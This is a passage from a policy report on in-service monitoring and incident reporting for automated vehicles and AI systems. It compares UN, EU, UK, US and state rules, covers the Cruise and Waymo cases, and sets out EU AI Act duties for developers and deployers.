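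The FDA also asked who should do the monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is probably true of tests on the model itself, but in the sepsis case, the hospital had the records that showed how badly the model was doing. If the FDA makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, it will have to make sure hospitals give them the data.

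## Automated vehicles: monitoring in service against a safety case

A robotaxi company usually runs its own cars, so it can collect data on their use without asking another organization. Under a new UN regulation, a manufacturer has to submit a safety case before approval, then monitor its vehicles on the road and report what goes wrong. No other industry that uses AI comes as close to routinely testing safety cases against real use.

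An automated driving system does all the driving under stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They resemble the triage vendor's conditions of use, except that the driving software can enforce many of them. For example, it can keep the car inside its permitted area, while the triage assistant can't detect whether a parent is typing for a child.

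| Rules | Evidence before release | Reports from the road | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case | Critical and significant occurrences, in short-term and periodic reports | Review the approval, though the link to the reports needs work |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Serious occurrences without delay, problems that need a fix within a month, and a yearly report | Require a fix or withdraw the approval |
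| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Proof that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Details left to later regulations | Change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| US federal crash-reporting order | None | Severe crashes within five days, lesser ones monthly | Investigate and press for a recall |
| California's permits | Test results and a safety plan | Collisions within 10 days, and regular figures for miles driven | Suspend the permit |

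### The UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two identical sets, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. Each party to the 1998 agreement must start bringing the rules into its own law or explain why it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration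 (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

After the vote, Regulation No. 185, the 1958 version, still has to pass a six-month objection period, which began with a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). This makes sense for a car that will meet far more situations than anyone can stage on a test track, but it also makes approval depend heavily on what the manufacturer learns later. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving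 systems* describes the safety case in the January 2026 draft as claims, arguments and evidence, the same three parts as in the AI literature.

Officials are still writing the guidance. A progress summary, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, covers report templates, safety performance indicators and confidentiality rules. A further proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but would not expect every analysis to lead to corrective action. If another driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light, for example, there may be nothing to correct. But a manufacturer could also review 50 cases of hard braking one at a time and find a plausible excuse for each, so it would need a threshold for the rate of hard braking to notice that 50 is too many.

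In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the regulation include leading safety performance indicators, more objective criteria for what counts as a reportable occurrence, and explicit steps from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These proposals suggest that the adopted text doesn't yet make clear when data from the road should reopen an approval. The UK has complained that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. If two manufacturers interpret it differently, their counts won't be comparable.

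### What the EU asks manufacturers to assume

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers self-parking cars and fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The amendment removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a manufacturer can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

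The 2022 regulation includes assumptions about other people on the road. For example, when an automated car turns across oncoming traffic, the rules assume that the oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and they say that driver shouldn't have to brake harder than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the driver travels about 21 metres before braking and another 32 metres before stopping, so the automated car has to leave a gap of at least 53 metres. If drivers took two seconds to react, they would need 60 metres.

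A manufacturer may use different values, but must then document its assumptions and support them with in-service monitoring data. This is close to a legal duty to test assumptions of use. The automated car is well equipped to test them because its sensors can record how soon and how hard oncoming drivers brake, whereas the triage vendor has no comparable way to observe the clinicians.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human drivers in similar services. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. The Korea Herald reports that robotaxi fleets in the US and China reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 10 hours a day, together they would need about a year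 to reach 30 million hours. A single manufacturer has fewer cars and changes its software often, so it can't wait for data on deaths to check whether its safety case was right.

This is why the Commission is interested in leading indicators. It tested several on a US collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, which contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, on the measure Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis model, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 88% at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision, which also takes speed into account, scored 83%. But these drivers were human, and the threshold for people may be wrong for an automated car, which reacts faster and may follow more closely without being more dangerous. Recognising a crash from the seconds around it is also easier than predicting from a month of driving how many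 crashes a fleet will have.

### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Ministers must then monitor authorised vehicles' performance against those principles and publish a report every year. The government, as well as the manufacturer, is therefore responsible for checking whether the original judgement still holds.

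It also separates two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle carries passengers with nobody on board who can take over, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey, including tasks such as dealing with a breakdown. Both must give the regulator information. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if doing so contributes to a death or serious injury.

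The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves the content and timing of companies' reports to later regulations, so it is not yet clear whether the reports will include the data needed to test a particular assumption, such as one about how often passengers leave a door open.

### Crashes without miles

The US collects crash reports but has no federal safety case to compare them with. In 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or injure a pedestrian. For fully automated systems, they also report less serious crashes monthly if the damage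 probably exceeds $1,000.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so the crash reports alone don't show crash rates. If one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 20 in 4 million, the first has three times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5. NHTSA would also need the operational profile, which describes the conditions the vehicles drove in, because driving in a crowded city centre at night is harder than driving on a suburban road at noon.

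Crash counts can also change because the reporting rules change. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report automated vehicles' crashes with any property damage. The amendment set a threshold of $1,000. If 30% of a company's reported crashes had involved only damage below that threshold, its monthly count would have fallen by 30% without any change in how its cars drove.

The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Manufacturers learn about widely varying shares of the crashes involving these systems. Some receive data automatically from their cars after a crash, while others may hear about it only if the owner complains. Manufacturers that receive data automatically will therefore report more crashes, and NHTSA warns against using the figures to rank companies.

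California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated vehicles, has long required companies that test there to report each year their mileage and every "disengagement", when a human driver takes over or the system gives up control. The state's Public Utilities Commission collects quarterly figures from companies that carry passengers. Disengagements are a poor indicator of safety, because a company can improve its record by telling test drivers to intervene later. In 2025 the department proposed asking companies for a safety case and replacing disengagement reports with reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has to pass it on to the department.

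### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. It moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

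This second movement mattered most for a safety case. Pulling over after a crash gets a car out of traffic, which is a reasonable way to reduce risk if the car correctly detects where everyone is, but the crash showed that it sometimes failed to do so.

Cruise told journalists about the other driver and the car's hard braking, but not about the dragging. The next day it met officials from several agencies and tried to show them a video that included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings and that Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports under the federal crash-reporting order. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency.

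| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless operations across the US |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigns |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine senior staff and lays off about a quarter of its employees |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission fines Cruise $112,500 |
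| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and pays $500,000 |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. A regulator that wants companies to report data honestly is therefore probably better off with the power to suspend permits than with fines of this size.

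In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a week would have one every ten weeks to two years. Because these collisions are so rare, the regulator may get only one report before the next injury, so that report has to be complete. The San Francisco crash would have counted as one crash on the federal form whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging.

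### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

The video showed one case, but the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to record vehicles passing illegally, and by 20 November it had found 19 incidents with Waymo cars since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo said it had changed its software to deal with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

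NHTSA asked Waymo about the Austin incidents on 3 December. Two days later Waymo said it would file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed in November. The district kept recording violations and had counted more than 20 by late January 2026, when the NTSB began its own investigation. The video started the federal inquiry, while the district's records showed that the problem was common and that the first fix hadn't solved it.

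The crash-reporting order could not have revealed this, because none of the cars hit anyone. Waymo pointed to its low rate of crashes with pedestrians, and its overall record may well be better than that of human drivers. But as the failure-rate formula shows, a good average can hide a high failure rate in a rare situation, and encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny share of all driving.

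Waymo's cars had presumably recorded every one of these buses, but if the software didn't detect that it had to stop, it probably wouldn't have flagged its own behaviour as a mistake. The district's cameras didn't depend on Waymo's software, just as a hospital's admission records don't depend on whether the triage assistant classified a case as routine.

The district's records were also incomplete, because they counted violations but not the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered. An official from the district's police force said that 98% of drivers who got one ticket never got another, and that Waymo's system didn't seem to be learning. But one piece of software drives all of Waymo's cars, so it encounters far more school buses than any one person does. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of 3.8% if Waymo's cars had encountered 500 stopped buses, but 0.04% if they had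 encountered 50,000. Calculating the actual rate would take the district's count of violations and a count of buses from Waymo. Even without that rate, both could see that the November update had not worked, because violations continued after it.

### When the developer runs the fleet

Waymo has records of every mile its cars drive and of the software each car was running. It can investigate a suspicious pattern across the whole fleet and update all the cars within days. The triage vendor needs contracts, audits and discounts to learn a fraction of this from its clinics. Robotaxi companies get this data more easily because they mostly operate their own cars and so don't have to persuade separate deployers to share it.

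The sector is a weaker model for AI sold to others because Waymo and Cruise ran their own vehicles. Even with data on close to 100% of usage, a developer can miss a problem, as Waymo did, or keep a fact from the authorities, as Cruise did. A developer that relies on a separate deployer can fail in the same ways, and it may also never receive the data. But a separate deployer can report problems independently. A clinic that sees a bad recommendation can complain about it, while nobody outside Waymo would have had much to report if the school buses hadn't carried cameras.

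The sector may come to look more like the rest of AI, with different organisations developing and deploying the system. The European Commission already distinguishes the manufacturer from the "transport service operator", the organisation that provides a service with automated vehicles, which could be a city bus company. But in-service reporting is defined as data from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer would have to get some of that data from the bus company. The Commission's October proposals would divide the duties between manufacturers and operators more clearly.

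A UK paper from the same meeting goes further and considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without regulators repeating the whole assessment for each vehicle. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also raises the problems that companies might withhold information from each other and that it could be unclear who is legally responsible. Like the laboratory whose model the triage vendor uses, the supplier might learn about a failure only after a passenger had told the taxi firm, the taxi firm had told the carmaker, and the carmaker had decided that the driving system was at fault.

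## What AI law requires developers and deployers to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies along such a chain to tell each other about certain problems. The developer, or "provider" in the Act, must monitor its system after release and report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers must tell the developer about dangers and incidents they notice. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as "high-risk", including AI for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The category also includes AI in some products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The triage assistant would probably be high-risk, with the vendor as its provider.

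### Logs that can stay with the clinic

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, partly so that developers can monitor them after release. Under Article 19, developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If the assistant runs on a clinic's own servers, the clinic holds the logs, and none of these articles requires it to send them to the vendor. If the vendor audits a clinic once a year and the clinic deletes its logs after the six-month minimum, half the year's logs will be gone.

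Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result, which is close to a record of human supervision but can't show how carefully anyone looked. The Act doesn't specifically require triage systems to log which clinician approved a recommendation.

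### What clinics must tell the vendor

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. Four of them involve telling the developer something.

| What the deployer finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Something relevant to the developer's monitoring | Inform the developer "where relevant" |
| Reason to think the system may be dangerous when people follow the instructions | Inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system |
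| A serious incident | Immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| The system is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems (public authorities only) | Inform the developer or distributor, and don't use the system |

The law's reporting requirements are weakest when an assumption about use is false, because the duty to report a danger covers only use that follows the vendor's instructions. If the instructions say that an assistant is for adults and a clinic uses it for children, the clinic may not have to report the danger until a child is seriously harmed. Before that, it has only a vague duty to inform the vendor "where relevant".

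The vendor can partly fix this by writing better instructions, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and base their monitoring on them. If the instructions require clinics to count patients under 16 and send the vendor the figure every month, a clinic that doesn't do so is arguably breaking the law as well as its contract. The clinic could argue that sending figures isn't part of using the assistant. No court has ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

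Some deployers have lighter duties. A bank meets the duty to monitor by following EU financial rules on internal governance. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so the developer of a face-matching system may never learn whether officers check its matches.

Unlike clinics, police who use AI to identify people from recorded footage must report on this use every year to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This is the only regular report on ordinary use that Article 26 requires, and it doesn't go to the developer.

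### A monitoring plan without a right to data

The developer must run a monitoring system based on a written plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the system must "actively and systematically" collect data on performance throughout the product's life. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so the developer must collect data that deployers have no clear duty to supply. The article also exempts the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers.

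The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Article 72 doesn't mention safety cases or their assumptions, but risk management under the Act covers foreseeable misuse and must take account of monitoring data. If the vendor relied on the 1% ceiling in its argument, it would struggle to defend a monitoring plan that never measured the share of children.

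The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let developers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. But a clinic with five AI products may then receive five different forms. Pratt and Tanjaya blamed poor reporting partly on the lack of agreed templates, and a voluntary one will help only if developers use it.

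The Act also covers the laboratory that supplies the vendor's model. The two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The vendor could use this agreement to require the laboratory to give notice of model updates. But the Act does not give the laboratory a right to learn how many clinics use the assistant or what they use it for.

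A related rule applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original developer must normally hand over technical documentation and describe known failures, but it doesn't have to do either if it clearly ruled out such a change. This gives developers a reason to formally exclude medical use. They may then have less contact with companies that ignore the exclusion, although those companies could tell them that the exclusion isn't working.

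### Reports of serious incidents

A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines. The developer has 15 days to report most incidents, 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

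These deadlines run from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the clinic's awareness counts, a clinic that waits 12 days to tell the vendor leaves the vendor three days to investigate and report. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025 (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement). Under that draft, the developer's duties pass to the deployer if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's commentary. The clinic therefore also has a reason to make sure its message reaches the vendor.

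After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. This may be awkward for a software vendor, which will want to install a fix at every clinic right away.

If the triage assistant is a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical devices already have their own reporting rules. The vendor would report the case of the child with meningitis under the device rules. It might have to report under the AI Act if the assistant illegally discriminated against patients from an ethnic minority. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, another law firm's summary, describes the same limit for other sectors with their own reporting rules.

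### What the amendments postponed

The Omnibus postponed most of these requirements. The requirements for logging and human oversight, and the duties of deployers, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

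Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, and until they apply, it is hard to see which systems a developer would have to monitor or report on.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date may be exempt for much longer, because the high-risk rules apply to them only after a significant change to their design. One sale before the date is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. For example, if the vendor sells the assistant to its first clinic in July 2028 and doesn't change the design, a clinic that subscribes in 2030 would have no duty under Article 26 to report anything to the vendor. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

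A change in use doesn't end the exemption. If the share of users who are children rose from 1% to 6% but the software stayed the same, the assistant would still be exempt. The vendor will probably update its software often enough to lose the exemption, though someone will have to decide which updates count as significant.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, which are classed as posing "systemic risk". A model currently falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code and that Meta refused to sign. Developers who don't sign must still comply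 with the Act, but can choose how.

The code's safety chapter comes closest in AI law to a duty to test assumptions about how models are used. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks each signatory to write a "Model Report" for the Commission's AI Office before releasing a model. The report must explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, much as a safety case would, and describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it.

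The relevant measures fit together like this. The figures for the misuse example are invented.

| Measure | What signatories commit to | In the misuse example |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems | At most 600 people a year attempt misuse |
| 7.2 | List the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail | 65 or more flagged accounts in a month |
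| 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | A monthly count of flagged accounts |
| 7.6 | Update the report if something has materially undermined the justification, such as a change in use | 71 accounts in March, so the developer recalculates the risk |
| 9.1 to 9.3 | Track, investigate and report serious incidents | A report if an attempt succeeds |

If attempts averaged 50 a month, there would be 65 or more in about one month in 40, so 71 is good evidence that the assumption is wrong. The threshold of 65 assumes that the developer detects every attempt. If it detects only half, 65 flagged accounts mean about 130 attempts, and the threshold should be much lower.

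Measure 7.2 calls for developers to state what would make their safety justification invalid, which is what the outside reviewers wanted from Google DeepMind's safety case. The code doesn't require these conditions to be numerical, and developers have tended to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without any way to measure them. Model Reports may be more specific than these general policies, but a condition such as "misuse becomes severe" would let a developer decide that its justification still held at almost any count.

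Measure 3.5 also leaves developers a lot of freedom. It only requires them to "take into account" 11 examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and information about breaches of the model's terms of use. None of the examples is a regular report from deployers. If a signatory runs its own product on the model, its monitoring has to include that product. The signatory has to describe how other companies' products use the model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", so a laboratory could satisfy this part of the code without knowing that the triage assistant exists.

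Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Use can change a great deal in that time. In early 2026, the number of weekly users of OpenAI's Codex was doubling about every nine weeks, a rate that would produce more than sevenfold growth in six months. A developer can skip the scheduled update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed and the model has no new tools, however much use has grown. The developer must still update the report if it has reason to think that the growth has materially undermined the report's justification, but it will notice this only if it measures use.

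Most of the code concerns large-scale harm. CSET lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The laboratory's Model Report would therefore probably not mention children with meningitis.

The code's incident rules also cover serious harm to a single person's health. The reporting deadlines are two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, starting when the signatory learns that its model was involved. For the child with meningitis, the laboratory would learn this only if the clinic or the hospital told the vendor about the case and the vendor told the laboratory.

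To shorten this route, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell other companies and users about any channel for reporting incidents directly to the developer or the authorities. Developers must also include in an incident report any pattern of near misses they have found that could be connected to the incident. Samwald and colleagues explain that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time a developer hears of the incident, so they want developers to keep records beforehand.

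The code binds signatories but not deployers, who may never see the assumptions that developers have made about them. Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises the code for this. A hospital that used a model for diagnosis could correct a developer's assumption that no hospital did so, but only if it knew about the assumption.

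### Powers to demand information

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require developers to supply information and give it access to their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For example, it could ask a signatory of the Code of Practice for the monitoring data behind its Model Report, or ask a developer that hasn't signed how it knows who uses its model. These powers are two months old, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

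The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over some finished AI systems. These are mainly products whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can do the following:

- ask a company for information, with fines for misleading answers even when answering is voluntary
- order a company to answer, or to give access to its system and explain it
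- order a company to keep data, which could stop it from deleting logs after six months
- inspect offices, copy records and question staff
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies

These powers wouldn't cover the triage assistant, because the vendor didn't build the model and the rules exclude medical devices. National authorities would supervise both the vendor and the clinics. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to cooperate with them, so an authority may be able to get records that a clinic has refused to give the vendor. But Article 26 doesn't require the authority to pass those records on. The authority could find that 6% of patients were children while the vendor still assumed 1% in its safety case.

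### California, New York and South Korea

Other AI laws rely even more on developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish their safety frameworks, which must also cover internal use of their models. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

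| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Signatories | Model Reports and serious incidents | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Normally by release for reports, 2 to 15 days for incidents |
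| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models | Results of their risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | No incident deadline in the Act itself |

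None of these provisions requires deployers to send developers routine usage data. The EU code comes closest to covering ordinary use, because a Model Report has to describe how people use the model.

California also requires large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In these cases the developer is also the deployer, so it doesn't have to get facts about the model's use from anyone else. The requirement could still have helped Google DeepMind's outside reviewers, though a summary of risk may not name the teams that use the model.

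California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The triage assistant could misdirect one child a month for years without causing an incident that the law was designed to cover.

### Whether deployers should have to report ordinary use

A law could fill the gap by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to answer a few questions from the developer at regular intervals. Clinics could not then avoid the questions by changing vendor, and the vendor would get figures from clinics that would not volunteer them.

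The main objection is the cost to small firms. In the earlier example, each clinic spends half an hour a month looking up patients' ages. That is six hours a year, or £180 at an assumed £30 an hour. This seems affordable for one product, but a clinic with ten AI products might face ten such requests and 60 hours of work a year.

Many small firms may also struggle to meet the duties already due to apply to them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some also treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer and a record of what that person did when the system behaved oddly. A firm in this position could be legally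 required to send figures without having reliable ones.

The Omnibus eases some duties for small developers, for example by letting more of them use a simpler quality management system. Lawmakers could go further and exempt small deployers from reporting. But if small clinics handled 60% of consultations, the vendor would again have records for only the other 40%, and could infer very little about the overall share of children.

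Asking small deployers for less would save staff time but could delay the discovery of problems. If the clinics looked up ages every three months instead of every month, each would save four hours a year, or 800 hours across all 200. The vendor might then discover a rise in the share of children two months later. If the share were 6% instead of 1%, that delay would mean about ten more urgent cases given a routine appointment. Monthly checks look worth the 800 hours in this example, though they might not be worth the time for a system that screens job applications.

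The law should also ask for counts instead of patients' records where it can. A new article in the AI Act lets deployers use sensitive data, such as health records, to look for bias, but only under strict conditions, including that they don't pass the data on to anyone else. A clinic could use this article to check whether the assistant does worse for some ethnic groups, but not to send the vendor the records used in the check.

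Deployers would need some legal protection as well. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the code is voluntary and written for developers. A law that required clinics to report how often staff approved recommendations without reading them could limit the use of those reports in court, while leaving patients free to sue on other evidence.

A narrow reporting duty like this seems worth the burden for high-risk systems. The Commission could reduce the work involved by including a standard one-page form in its 2027 guidance on monitoring plans, but requiring clinics to fill it in would take legislation.

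## Limits set by jurisdiction and customer location

If EU law required clinics to fill in such a form, the requirement would be hard to enforce against a clinic in Morocco, even one whose patients live in France. When a product crosses borders, it matters where the developer is established, where the deployer is, where the data is, and where the harm occurs. These places can be in four countries with different laws, though people often don't distinguish between them.

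### One patient and four countries

Suppose the triage vendor is a US company that runs its assistant on rented servers in Frankfurt. One of its customers is a telephone clinic in Casablanca, which a French insurer pays to answer its members' calls at night. A man in Lyon calls with chest pain. The assistant recommends a routine appointment, a clinician in Casablanca approves it, and the man has a heart attack the next morning.

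| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the developer established? | US | The FDA can inspect the vendor if the assistant is a medical device there |
| Where is the deployer? | Morocco | Moroccan law decides who may inspect the clinic or open its files |
| Where is the data? | Germany | EU data protection law restricts sending sessions to the US |
| Where did the harm occur? | France | A hospital in Lyon knows the outcome, and French courts can probably hear the man's claim |

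If the vendor moved its servers to Virginia, only the third answer would change. A customer who is told that a product is "hosted in Europe" therefore learns very little about who can investigate an accident.

The evidence is split across borders too, between the vendor's log of the session, the clinic in Casablanca and the hospital in Lyon.

### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers deployers in the EU, as well as developers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU, regardless of where the servers are. For example, if a Moroccan clinic uses a US vendor's system and a man acts on its recommendation in Lyon, the duties for high-risk systems should cover both the vendor and the clinic once those duties apply.

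*The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* calls the clause on output novel and far-reaching. It traces the clause to a worry that companies would send data out of the EU, have an AI system process it there, and use the results in the EU. The insurer's arrangement with the clinic resembles this. The clause covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so the Act covers the laboratory only if it has put its model on the EU market.

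The law is less clear when output reaches the EU without the developer's knowledge. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), written before the Act's adoption, points out that the article applies where output "is used" in the EU, while the explanatory recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the vendor's contract limits the clinic to patients in Morocco and the clinic takes the insurer's calls anyway, the Act covers the vendor under the article's wording, but the vendor could cite the recital and reply that it never intended the output to be used in the EU.

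Summaries of the Act differ on this point. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, from a law firm, uses the "intended" wording. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Act as covering any system whose use has an impact on people in the EU. If a French tourist followed a wrong recommendation while visiting the Casablanca clinic and fell ill after flying home, his case would fit the German description but probably not the article, because he used the output in Morocco.

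The vendor should therefore treat "all patients are in Morocco" as an assumption of use and test it, for example by counting callers' phone numbers by country code.

Even if the Act clearly covers the clinic, a French authority can't search an office in Casablanca, and Moroccan courts are unlikely to collect its fines. The Act partly solves this problem for foreign developers, who must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as Bird & Bird explain. Authorities can ask the representative for documents. But foreign deployers don't have to appoint one, so the authority could get the developer's monitoring plan this way, but not clinic files that the developer never had.

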